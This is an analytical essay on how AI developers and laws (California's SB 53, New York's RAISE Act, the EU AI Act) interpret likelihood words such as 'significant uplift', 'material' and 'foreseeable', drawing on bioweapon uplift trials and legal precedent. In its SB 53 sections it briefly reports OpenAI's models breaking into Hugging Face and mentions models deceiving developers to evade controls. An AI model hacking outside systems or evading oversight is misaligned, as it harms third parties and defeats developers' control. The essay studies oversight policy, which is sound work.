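Most of these thresholds depend on whether a model helps people "significantly" or "meaningfully" with something dangerous. The most direct test is an uplift trial, in which researchers divide people into two groups, ideally at random, and give both the same task. One group can use the model, and the other serves as the control group without it. The task stands in for part of a harmful process, since researchers can't ask volunteers to carry out all of it. Graders then score the results, preferably without knowing who had the model.

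Researchers can express uplift as a ratio or a difference. If 10% of the control group succeed and 25% of the group with the model do, the uplift is 2.5-fold, or 15 percentage points. With 20 people in each group, that would be two successes against five, which could easily be luck. A good report therefore also gives the range of effects that fit the data.

These trials are slow and expensive, and developers have published few of them. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven developers in July 2025 and listed only one trial, by Anthropic.

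### Anthropic's 2.8-fold cut-off

Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes a trial in which participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte scored the plans. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average score of 80% in the group with access to the model would indicate a dangerous level of ability. It also said that uplift of at least fivefold would create "significant additional risk" and that uplift of at most 2.8-fold would keep the risk acceptable.

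Anthropic used the same ratios in May 2025 for its next models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, this time with groups of 8–10 people.

| Model | Average score, internet only | Average score with the model | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, outside participants | 24% | 50% | About 2.1 | Below the threshold |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic staff | 27% | 57% | About 2.1 | Below the threshold |
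| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 42% | 1.70 | Below the threshold |
| Claude Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 2.53 | Too close to rule out |

Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the 2.8 cut-off, but Anthropic called the result "sufficiently close" and, taking other tests into account, applied its stronger safeguards. With such small groups, this was sensible. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 percentage points on both scores without defining it. If the margin is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.7 to 3.6.

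The ratio also depends on how the graders award points. When Deloitte updated its scoring rubric, the measured uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from about 2.1-fold to 1.53-fold, though the model hadn't changed. That is a drop of more than a quarter, while Opus 4 was only a tenth below the cut-off, which Anthropic still kept at 2.8-fold.

No model could have reached the fivefold cut-off in the Opus 4 trial, so knowing that a model fell below it ruled nothing out. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4. Anthropic gave an alternative criterion, "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but didn't define the term. If it means the difference between the two scores, no model could have met that criterion either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. If it means the score of the group with the model, a model could have reached 0.8. Anthropic had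 derived its ratios for "real-world" trials, where a fivefold rise would be possible because far fewer people would presumably succeed without help. It applied them to a written exercise to be conservative.

A score of 63% doesn't mean a 63% chance of success, either. Every participant made at least one critical mistake, so it's possible that none of the plans in either group would have worked. In that case the model improved the plans a lot without enabling anyone to carry one out.

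Anthropic justifies the two ratios only by referring to its "threat analysis", so outsiders can't check why 2.8 is acceptable and 3.5 might not be. Its February 2026 risk report simply listed 2.8-fold as the threshold for stronger safeguards. Anthropic also reused the Opus 4 result for the newer Claude Opus 4.6, which it had not tested in a trial because it was reserving trials for weaker models that might not need the safeguards. Skipping trials of stronger models saves money, and those models get the safeguards anyway, but how much they help remains unknown.

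The contents list of Anthropic's April 2026 safety report shows that the company ran two uplift trials for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. An unofficial summary, *Section 2*, gives one trial's result as an average of about four critical failures. Counting failures is probably a better guide to whether a plan would work, but nobody can compare that number with a 2.8-fold cut-off.

### "Modest" in the laboratory, "substantial" on a computer

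Writing a plan is very different from working in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks that together resembled part of the work of making a virus. Half could use the internet without AI, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters for dangerous requests.

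The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But the group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further before failing. The researchers pooled the data and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), a benefit they called "modest".

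In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on computer-based biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and most did a single task, either with or without AI. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers called this uplift "substantial".

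| Trial | People | Ratio | 95% range | Description of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Number not given | About 2.1 | Not given | Uplift "still limited" |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 8–10 per group | 2.53 | Not given | "Sufficiently close" to the threshold |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory | 153 | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 | "Modest" |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer | 57 | 4.16 | 2.63–6.87 | "Substantial" |

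The ranges in the last two rows don't overlap, even though both teams used models from mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4. The tasks probably explain most of the difference. Zhang and colleagues used the kind of question that models answer well, and found that models working alone often beat novices who used them. Laboratory work also requires manual skill and trained observation. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any other resource, including the AI models.

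If a company applied Anthropic's 2.8-fold cut-off, the model would pass on the laboratory result, because even the top of the range is below 2.8, but fail on the computer result. The laboratory trial deserves more weight because it is closer to a real attack, but participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately. Modest effects at each step could also compound. If an attack needed five independent steps and a model made each 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack would be 1.42⁵, or almost six, times as likely to succeed. This didn't seem to happen in the trial, where the researchers' estimate for the core sequence was only 1.32.

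Both trials used models that are now more than a year old, which is hard to avoid. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic described the results of an extensive laboratory trial it had supported as "ambiguous", partly because stronger models appear before such studies finish. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also concluded that variable biological data and the importance of hands-on skill make credible baselines harder to set.

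### Three senses of "significant"

When researchers call a difference significant, they usually mean that chance alone does not easily explain it. In ordinary English, the word means large. A safety committee needs to know whether the difference noticeably changes the expected harm.

One result from the laboratory trial is significant only in the statistical sense. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large favouring the AI group would appear in about one trial in 40, which meets the usual standard for statistical significance. But the success rate with AI was only 1.28 times the rate without it, and growing cells is a routine skill that doesn't enable an attack by itself. The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. The result narrowly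 misses the standard when dropouts are included, and the researchers tested several tasks, which made it more likely that at least one would show a significant gap by chance.

A large effect can also go undetected. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few people succeeded that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A finding of "no significant difference" therefore can't rule out an increase that is significant in the ordinary sense. The main result on its own is compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely.

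In Anthropic's plan-writing trial, Opus 4 had a large effect that was probably not due to chance. How much that effect matters for risk depends on whether better plans make attacks more likely even when they still contain critical mistakes.

Developers can also judge uplift "significant" without deciding that a model has crossed a threshold. In its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model hadn't crossed the threshold for new weapons, which by then was about replacing scarce experts. The finding of significant uplift would have been harder to reconcile with the threshold's April wording, "significantly help".

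A statistical test may not be much use for judgments like this one. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the human evaluations behind Anthropic's verdict on the next model may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

### How much risk a threefold rise adds

A ratio leaves out how likely the harm was to begin with. Here are three invented cases, each involving an attack that would kill 100,000 people:

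| Case | Yearly chance before the model | Yearly chance with the model | Ratio | Added expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 | 200 |
| C | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 50 |

The attack becomes three times as likely in both A and B, so most people would probably accept "significantly more likely" for both. But the model adds 100 times as much risk in B as in A. A committee with a 2.8-fold cut-off would take no action in C, even though the model adds 25 times as much risk there as in A.

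A difference can also mislead if readers don't consider how many people it applies to. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how trial results might translate into the risk of an epidemic caused by an individual or a very small group. In one scenario, AI raises the share of people who could make a virus in a laboratory from about 1% to 11% among those with science bachelor's degrees, and from about 20% to 40% among those with PhDs in laboratory biology.

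The PhDs gain 20 percentage points and the bachelor's graduates gain 10. But the ratio is 2 for the PhDs, which is below a 2.8-fold cut-off, and 11 for the graduates, which is well above it. The ratio happens to be the better guide to risk here, because there are about 20 million graduates and only 150,000 PhDs. The model would add about two million capable people among the graduates and 30,000 among the PhDs.

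Righetti estimates that if AI also helped attackers with planning, and nobody added safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%, adding roughly 12,000 expected deaths per year. The estimates are very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the higher figure, but the median estimates from 11 outside reviewers were only somewhat lower, at 0.1% and 0.6%.

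This approach lets a committee debate specific estimates instead of the word "significant". For example, Righetti's baseline is about 2,000 expected deaths per year. If a 2.8-fold result in a trial meant a 2.8-fold rise in actual risk, a model at Anthropic's "acceptable" limit would raise that to 5,600, an increase of 3,600 deaths per year. Anthropic surely wouldn't call that acceptable. It presumably assumed a lower baseline or expected much of the uplift to disappear outside a trial, but a reader can't tell which from the ratio.

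### One model, four baselines

The baseline matters just as much when researchers measure ability. Suppose 45% of novices complete some task with a new model. The success rates without it are also invented:

| What novices have without the new model | Success without it | Ratio | Verdict with a 2.8-fold cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search, no AI | 10% | 4.5 | Fails |
| The tools of 2021 | 12% | 3.75 | Fails |
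| The AI models of 2023 | 18% | 2.5 | Passes |
| Today's rival models | 40% | 1.1 | Passes |

The model's ability is the same in every row. If uplift is measured against today's competing models, almost any model would pass as long as a similar one was already available, which is how risk creep happens.

Developers use different baselines from this table, and OpenAI uses the one in the second row. According to the Frontier Model Forum, in June 2025 Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline, while Microsoft compared its models with currently available tools, including models that anyone can download. Meta asked whether a model enabled something that people couldn't already do with existing tools, including other companies' frontier models.

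In all the trials described here, the control group had the internet but no AI, so the results correspond most closely to the first row. They are weak evidence of whether a model is more dangerous than competing models. Even the fixed baselines are hard to reproduce, because a control group in 2025 could read web pages that didn't exist in 2021 or 2023. Anthropic's phrase "tools available in 2023" in the Opus 4 report is also ambiguous, because those tools included capable chatbots that Anthropic's control group didn't have. If 2023 chatbots would have raised the control group's score from 25% to 30%, the ratio for Opus 4 would have been 2.1 instead of 2.53.

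### Agreement on "non-expert uplift"

The main evidence that developers agree on a standard is the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). The Forum describes an "emerging consensus" that a model crosses an important threshold when it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use biological threats, compared with other available resources. These are the thresholds it quotes from its members in May 2025, some of which have since changed:

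| Developer | Wording | Who gets the help |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "Material uplift" | Someone who isn't an expert in the subject |
| Anthropic | "Significantly assist" | People with a basic science or technical background |
| Google DeepMind | "Significantly assist", giving a "substantial increase in ability" | A poorly resourced person or group |
| Meta | "Sufficient" capabilities to succeed | Small groups with low or moderate skill |
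| Microsoft | "Meaningful uplift", or "significantly lowers the barriers" | Medium-skilled people for the first, low-skilled for the second |
| OpenAI | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Novices with a basic relevant background |

The developers all consider it important to test whether a model helps people who aren't experts, so researchers know whom to recruit for a trial. The Forum treats the threshold mainly as a reason to assess a model further or add safeguards, since information alone may not get an attacker past practical obstacles such as access to a laboratory.

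But they don't agree on a quantity. The Forum acknowledges that "significant" is ambiguous, that developers have to use their own judgment, and that this makes it harder to compare standards between companies. It suggests that agreeing on what counts as significant "may be useful" and treats the choice of baseline as an open question. The Forum also states that all the thresholds use "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but the passages it quotes from Meta contain none of these words.

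The Forum also helped to fund the laboratory trial. In their paper, Hong and colleagues refer to the "absence of consensus on what constitutes meaningful novice uplift" and cite the Forum as a source. Given the same trial result, such as a 2.5-fold increase in success, each of the six companies could have called it significant or not without departing from the standard they had agreed on.

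## "Foreseeable", "material" and "reasonably likely" in law

Under its own policy, a company makes the final decision about whether a model's uplift is "significant". Legislators can instead give the final decision to a regulator or a judge, who then has to interpret the likelihood words in the law.

The main laws of this kind are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, also covers an Illinois law. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. No court seems to have interpreted the likelihood words in any of these laws yet, so the best guide to how judges might interpret them is older law on subjects such as accidents, company accounts and mergers.

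### California's "foreseeable and material risk"

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model "will materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

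The legislature specified the size of the disaster in numbers but described its likelihood only as "foreseeable" and "material", and defined neither word. "Foreseeable" refers to a standard of conduct. A risk is foreseeable if a sensible developer would have seen it coming, so even a very improbable event can be foreseeable.

The word "material" must therefore exclude most of the risks that fall outside the statute. Courts generally assume that every word in a statute has some effect, so there must be foreseeable risks that aren't material. It's hard to know which ones, because "material" could mean that the chance of a disaster is more than trivial, or that the risk is important given both its chance and its size.

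Suppose one model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills ten million people, and another has a 1 in 10 chance of causing an accident that kills 60. If only the probability matters, the accident is a material risk and the pandemic probably isn't. But the pandemic is the more serious risk if the number of deaths also matters, because its expected death toll is 100 and the accident's is six.

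Developers also have to explain how they identify models whose capabilities "could pose" a catastrophic risk. In full, the criterion is whether a model *could* pose a *foreseeable and material* risk that it *will materially contribute* to a disaster. The word "could" makes this criterion easier to meet, because even a model that probably doesn't pose such a risk can meet it.

The law is more exact about the baseline. It excludes risks from information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained model, like those behind chatbots). This guards against risk creep, because a developer can't excuse its model's answers by pointing out that a rival's foundation model gives the same ones.

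### What the California definition triggers

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mostly determines what developers have to write about. The law doesn't prohibit anyone from releasing a model that poses such a risk. A large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model and, normally every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of models it uses internally.

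The developer makes all of these judgments first. Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's penalties, and a court then decides whether the developer broke the law.

The ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk could lead to a dispute over likelihood words. Suppose a company tells the public that a risk is "very low" but estimates it at 10% in an internal memo. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The company could argue that its staff honestly considered 10% very low, but it would still need a court to find the statement reasonable. In ruling on that, a judge could set an upper limit on the probabilities that "very low" can describe.

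Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Most kinds of incident covered by the term involve death, injury, or actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

That exception didn't help when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, in the state's view, the break-in didn't meet the reporting threshold. There were no known injuries, so the deception clause was probably the only one that could have applied. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor made a mistake by vetoing his earlier, broader bill and signing this one.

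If a model caused a disaster by a route that no expert had imagined, its developer could argue that the risk was not "foreseeable" and that it therefore had nothing to report. A court would probably reject this argument, since judges in accident cases often require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable.

If an incident poses an "imminent" risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours. "Imminent" is mainly about time, so a 5% chance that an escaped model will shut down a hospital tonight could be imminent, but a 90% chance that it will do so next year isn't.

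By January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology has to recommend whether to update the law's three definitions of the models and companies it covers. The department has to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered and whether coverage could be simpler to determine. These considerations are close to the tests of checkability and agreement. The legislature left "catastrophic risk" out of the review, although that definition would benefit from these tests more than one based on computing power or revenue does.

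### New York drops "probable" and "unreasonable"

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes an early version of New York's RAISE Act in which harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. "Probable" is a probability word, and it would have excluded many of the risks that "foreseeable" covers.

That version also prohibited a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Wiener's vetoed bill had a similar ban. "Unreasonable" is no more precise than "material", but under both bills an unreasonable risk could have stopped a release.

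In March 2026, New York's governor signed amendments that brought the act close to California's. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, explains that "catastrophic risk" replaced the earlier term for serious harm. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same "foreseeable and material" definition as SB 53 and does not ban deployment. It therefore covers more improbable harms than the early version but has weaker rules for them.

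Two differences still affect how people will apply the words. In New York, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened or learning enough to establish a "reasonable belief" that one has. If engineers find strong signs on Monday that a model deceived its monitors, and managers argue about the evidence until Friday, the deadline may already have passed. A California developer in the same position could argue that it hadn't "discovered" an incident until the managers agreed.

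New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the act. The office could presumably publish examples of material and immaterial risks, so developers wouldn't have to wait for a lawsuit to learn what "material" means. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no general power to write rules. A New York rule wouldn't bind a Californian court, but a judge there interpreting the same phrase might well find it useful.

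### "Reasonably foreseeable" and "acceptable" in the EU

The AI Act's main term for this kind of danger is "systemic risk". It means a risk that comes with the abilities of the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Developers of these models must assess and mitigate "possible" systemic risks. "Reasonably" excludes far-fetched scenarios and "significant" excludes small effects, but no word in the definition sets a minimum probability.

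Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to treat four risks as systemic for every model the safety chapter covers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. So they don't have to argue about whether a biological attack, for example, is reasonably foreseeable, but they still have to decide for themselves whether other risks are systemic.

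The code also requires developers to decide whether the risks are "acceptable", and to proceed only if they are. A developer chooses its own level of acceptable risk, as CSET pointed out, but has to justify it. It defines measurable risk tiers, adds a safety margin, and sends the European Commission's AI Office its reasons for going ahead, along with the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. These requirements don't settle what "acceptable" means, but they give a regulator something more definite to check.

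| Law or code | Likelihood words | What they trigger | Who judges first | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "Foreseeable and material risk" | Frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports | Developer | A court, if the Attorney General sues |
| RAISE Act | "Foreseeable and material risk" | Similar duties, with faster incident reports | Developer | A court, if the Attorney General sues |
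| AI Act | "Reasonably foreseeable negative effects" | Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | Developer | The Commission, then the EU's courts |
| EU code | "Acceptable" | Permission to proceed, or more safeguards | Developer | The Commission, using its powers under the act |

In every row, the developer judges its own model first. But the Commission can evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Neither state law gives officials a comparable power to take a model off the market because of the risk it poses.

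### How companies use the legal words

California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a company's choice of likelihood word can become a legal standard. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework, not its Preparedness Framework, to meet this requirement. The governance framework covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", which matches the statute's wording except for "of severe harm". It gives risks of more than 50 deaths as an example, whereas the statute also counts serious injuries.

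OpenAI has combined this phrase with European vocabulary and some of its own. If the remaining risk from a model exceeds "acceptable risk levels", OpenAI won't deploy it without further measures that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. To enforce this, an Attorney General would have to prove that a risk was above a level that OpenAI hasn't published. But OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so the state might be able to obtain those estimates.

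The governance framework mentions OpenAI's practice of acting when it is "unable to rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold only as an example of a safety margin, so OpenAI could probably drop the practice without breaching the framework.

OpenAI also warns that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The Preparedness Framework contains the instruction to "halt further development" of a Critical model, so the duty to comply with a published framework may not cover that instruction. The ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk could still apply if OpenAI told the public it would halt development and then didn't.

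Anthropic keeps the two vocabularies further apart. It uses terms such as "catastrophic risk" in their plain meaning in its Responsible Scaling Policy and leaves the statutory definitions to separate compliance documents. This makes the policy easier to read and lets Anthropic cover dangers that the laws omit, but a reader has to check which document a statement comes from to know what it commits the company to.

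### Federal proposals

Congress hasn't enacted any of the proposals to regulate frontier AI. In November, Barmann (2026) noted in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that a comprehensive bill was still pending, even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

Anthropic has also drafted a bill of its own. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), which relies on a confidential draft obtained by Politico, describes a power to block models that "could" cause a disaster of about the size in California's law. Three parties would judge the model in turn:

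- An independent evaluator, whom the developer may pay, would assess the model and report a dangerous finding to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
- The department would have to take the evidence to a federal court in Washington.
- A judge would decide whether to stop the release.

No other federal agency could suspend the model, so the likelihood words would have much greater consequences than in California, where they lead mainly to paperwork. A judge might block almost any highly capable model by taking "could" literally, or never block one by requiring proof that a disaster was probable. The draft reportedly mirrors California's language, so the judge might also have to decide what makes a risk "material" while a company waits to release its product.

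The choice of word would matter even more if Congress limited the power to "imminent" risks, the term California and New York use for their 24-hour warnings. A model might be very likely to help someone build a weapon within two years and still pose no imminent risk when it is released. Congress could reasonably require imminence for an emergency power to shut a model down, but the same requirement in a rule about releases would exclude most of the dangers developers test for.

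### Foreseeable risks that people may ignore

Accident law used "foreseeable" long before AI law did. In *Bolton v. Stone*, an English case from 1951, a batsman hit a ball out of a cricket ground and it struck a woman standing in the road. Batsmen had hit balls out of the ground about six times in 30 years, so the club could foresee that it would happen again. The House of Lords still decided that the club wasn't negligent, because the chance of hurting someone was small enough for a reasonable person to ignore.

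A case from Sydney, *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)*, limited this excuse in 1966. A ship had leaked oil into the harbour, and the oil caught fire, which was foreseeable but very unlikely. The judges held the ship's operators liable because a fire would do great damage and the crew could have stopped the leak at no cost. Judge Learned Hand had put a similar idea into a formula in an American case in 1947. A defendant is negligent if

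*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of taking a precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the size of the loss.

In these cases, courts considered a risk if it was foreseeable, but their verdict depended on how probable the harm was, how bad it would be and how much it would have cost to prevent. This suggests that "foreseeable" will exclude few AI risks by itself, especially because developers publish long reports about the dangers they foresee. But SB 53 doesn't direct judges to weigh the cost of precautions when they decide whether a risk is catastrophic, so they can't simply apply the whole test from these cases.

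California's Attorney General is already using the word "foreseeable" against OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models that it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint also points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for almost a decade. Barmann reported OpenAI's reply that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI may have a fair complaint about being singled out, but if every major lab has identified the problem, the attack is harder to describe as unforeseeable.

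Not writing about risks would be a poor defence, because "foreseeable" normally depends on what a reasonable developer would have anticipated. A company that didn't look for risks can still lose. But written warnings are easy evidence for a prosecutor to find, so the term "foreseeable" may discourage frank ones.

### "Reasonably likely" in US securities rules

Companies that sell shares to the American public must tell investors about known trends and uncertainties that are "reasonably likely" to have a material effect on their finances. In 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained that this threshold is lower than "more likely than not" and higher than "remote".

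"More likely than not" means above 50%, so under the explanation a company can't keep quiet about a known problem just because it puts the chance at 45%. "Remote" has no number, so companies can still disagree about whether 5% or 15% is enough. The explanation also gives "likely" a meaning that people outside securities law wouldn't expect. An American intelligence analyst would call a 40% chance "unlikely", but a securities lawyer would probably have to treat it as "reasonably likely".

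Since 1989, the SEC has also told managers to make the judgment in two steps. They first ask whether the trend or event is likely to happen. If they determine that it isn't reasonably likely, they don't have to disclose it. If they can't determine this, they must assume that it *will* happen and disclose it unless they determine that a material effect isn't reasonably likely.

Under this procedure, uncertainty favors disclosure, much as it favors caution when OpenAI uses "cannot rule out" in its decisions. But a manager only has to rule out a reasonable likelihood, not every possibility. The manager can therefore conclude that disclosure isn't required, whereas "cannot rule out", taken literally, would apply to every risk.

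### "Probable", "reasonably possible" and "remote" in accounting

American accountants use a three-step verbal scale to decide what to do about possible losses, such as those from a lawsuit. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the country's accounting rules, introduced the scale in 1975.

| Term | Official definition | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | Likely to occur | Deducts the loss from its profits, if it can estimate the amount |
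| Reasonably possible | More than remote but less than likely | Describes the possible loss in a note to its accounts |
| Remote | A slight chance | Usually nothing |

Each step triggers a specific action, as the thresholds in AI safety frameworks are supposed to. But the definitions replace one likelihood word with another, so researchers have asked auditors for numbers. Surveys since the 1980s suggest that auditors start to call a loss "probable" at around 70% on average, although individuals differ widely. Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1995), in *Context-Dependence of Auditors' Interpretations of the SFAS No. 5 Probability Expressions*, found that the numbers also change with the context. These professionals were applying a standard that was already two decades old, so this variation is some of the best evidence that practice alone doesn't make people use a verbal scale uniformly.

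International accounting rules, which most countries outside the United States use, define "probable" as more likely than not. A company with a 60% chance of losing a lawsuit would have to deduct the loss under those rules, while many American auditors would ask it only to disclose the possible loss in a note.

Auditors rely on a company's lawyers to judge its chances in court, and in 1975 the American Bar Association adopted its own definitions for lawyers' replies to auditors. Under these, a loss is "probable" only if the client's prospects of winning are "slight". A lawyer might therefore refuse to call a 75% chance of losing "probable", though the auditor would. Lawyers have good reason to be cautious, since the other side could use an admission that the client will probably lose.

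The accounting scale works better than "material" alone would. Auditors may disagree about how to classify a 60% or 75% chance, but they have three ordered categories and would hardly call a 90% chance "remote". They also get plenty of practice, because lawsuits end and companies can then compare the result with what they expected.

### "Material" as probability times magnitude

The main American case on whether an uncertain event is "material" concerned a merger. Basic Incorporated, a manufacturer, publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating a merger, although it was. Shareholders who sold before the companies announced the deal sued because they had missed the higher price.

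In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected a rule, used by some lower courts, that merger talks weren't material until the two sides had agreed on the price and structure of the deal. The Court acknowledged that the rule would be easier to follow, but reasoned that investors might care about a merger long before that point. It adopted a test from a 1968 case, under which a court balances the probability of an event against its expected magnitude for the company. A merger can transform a small company, so talks can be material even if they will probably fail.

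The Court described the evidence judges should look for, but didn't state how probable a merger has to be to count as material. Board resolutions, instructions to bankers and actual negotiations all suggest a deal is more probable. The size of the companies and the likely premium over the share price indicate its magnitude. These facts are much easier to check than a manager's private estimate of the odds. A judge in an AI case could look for similar signs, such as failed safety tests, warnings from staff or a decision to pause training.

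The test gives less help with extreme disasters. Suppose a court decided that 100 expected deaths made a risk material:

| Deaths if the disaster happens | Smallest material probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |

Almost any foreseeable risk of the largest disasters would be material, and nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe accurately enough to tell 1 in 10 million from 1 in a million. That may be tolerable in SB 53, where a material risk leads to reports and assessments, but it would be much more troublesome in a law that blocked releases because of a material risk.

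The SEC said in 1989 that the balancing test from *Basic* doesn't apply to "reasonably likely", because managers consider an event's likelihood and size separately. If they determine that an event has only a 1% chance and therefore isn't reasonably likely, they don't have to consider its size, even if it would bankrupt the company. Under *Basic*, the same 1% chance could be material because the consequences are so severe. A legislator who borrows language from securities law should therefore know that "reasonably likely" can exclude improbable catastrophes, while "material" can cover almost all of them.

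Later cases have ruled out some shortcuts for deciding what is "material", but they haven't set a percentage. In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), the maker of a cold remedy had received reports that some users had lost their sense of smell. It argued that the reports weren't material because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously declined to make statistical significance a general requirement, since doctors and regulators act on weaker evidence and investors might too.

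AI developers may face this body of law directly. Anthropic stated in a share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its AI research threshold, and investors can sue over material misstatements in a prospectus. Courts might therefore interpret a developer's likelihood words in a case about share prices before they do so in a case about safety.

### Whether courts can make the words more precise

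Lawyers distinguish rules, which are precise, such as a speed limit, from standards, which are vague, such as "drive with reasonable care". Legislators often prefer standards for new technology because they can't anticipate every case, and they expect courts and regulators to fill in the details. A 2023 rule that defined dangerous models by the tests they could pass might have been useless by 2026, while the standard "foreseeable and material" can apply to any model.

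Courts have sometimes made a likelihood word much more precise. In 1980, the Supreme Court reviewed a limit on workers' exposure to benzene, which causes cancer. The leading opinion required the safety regulator to show a "significant risk" before setting such a limit. It said a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. These examples differ by a factor of a million. The regulator then adopted one in a thousand over a working lifetime as a benchmark, and has used it for many other substances.

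This is a good precedent for putting numbers on "significant", but the regulator could estimate the risk from records of cancer among exposed workers. AI developers have no comparable data for catastrophes.

Catastrophes should also produce very few lawsuits. Suppose five developers each release four frontier models a year, and each model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Courts would see one such case every 50 years on average. In those 50 years, the developers would have to send California 1,000 quarterly summaries of their internal risk assessments, if they had assessments to summarise each quarter. Developers will therefore apply the words far more often than judges will.

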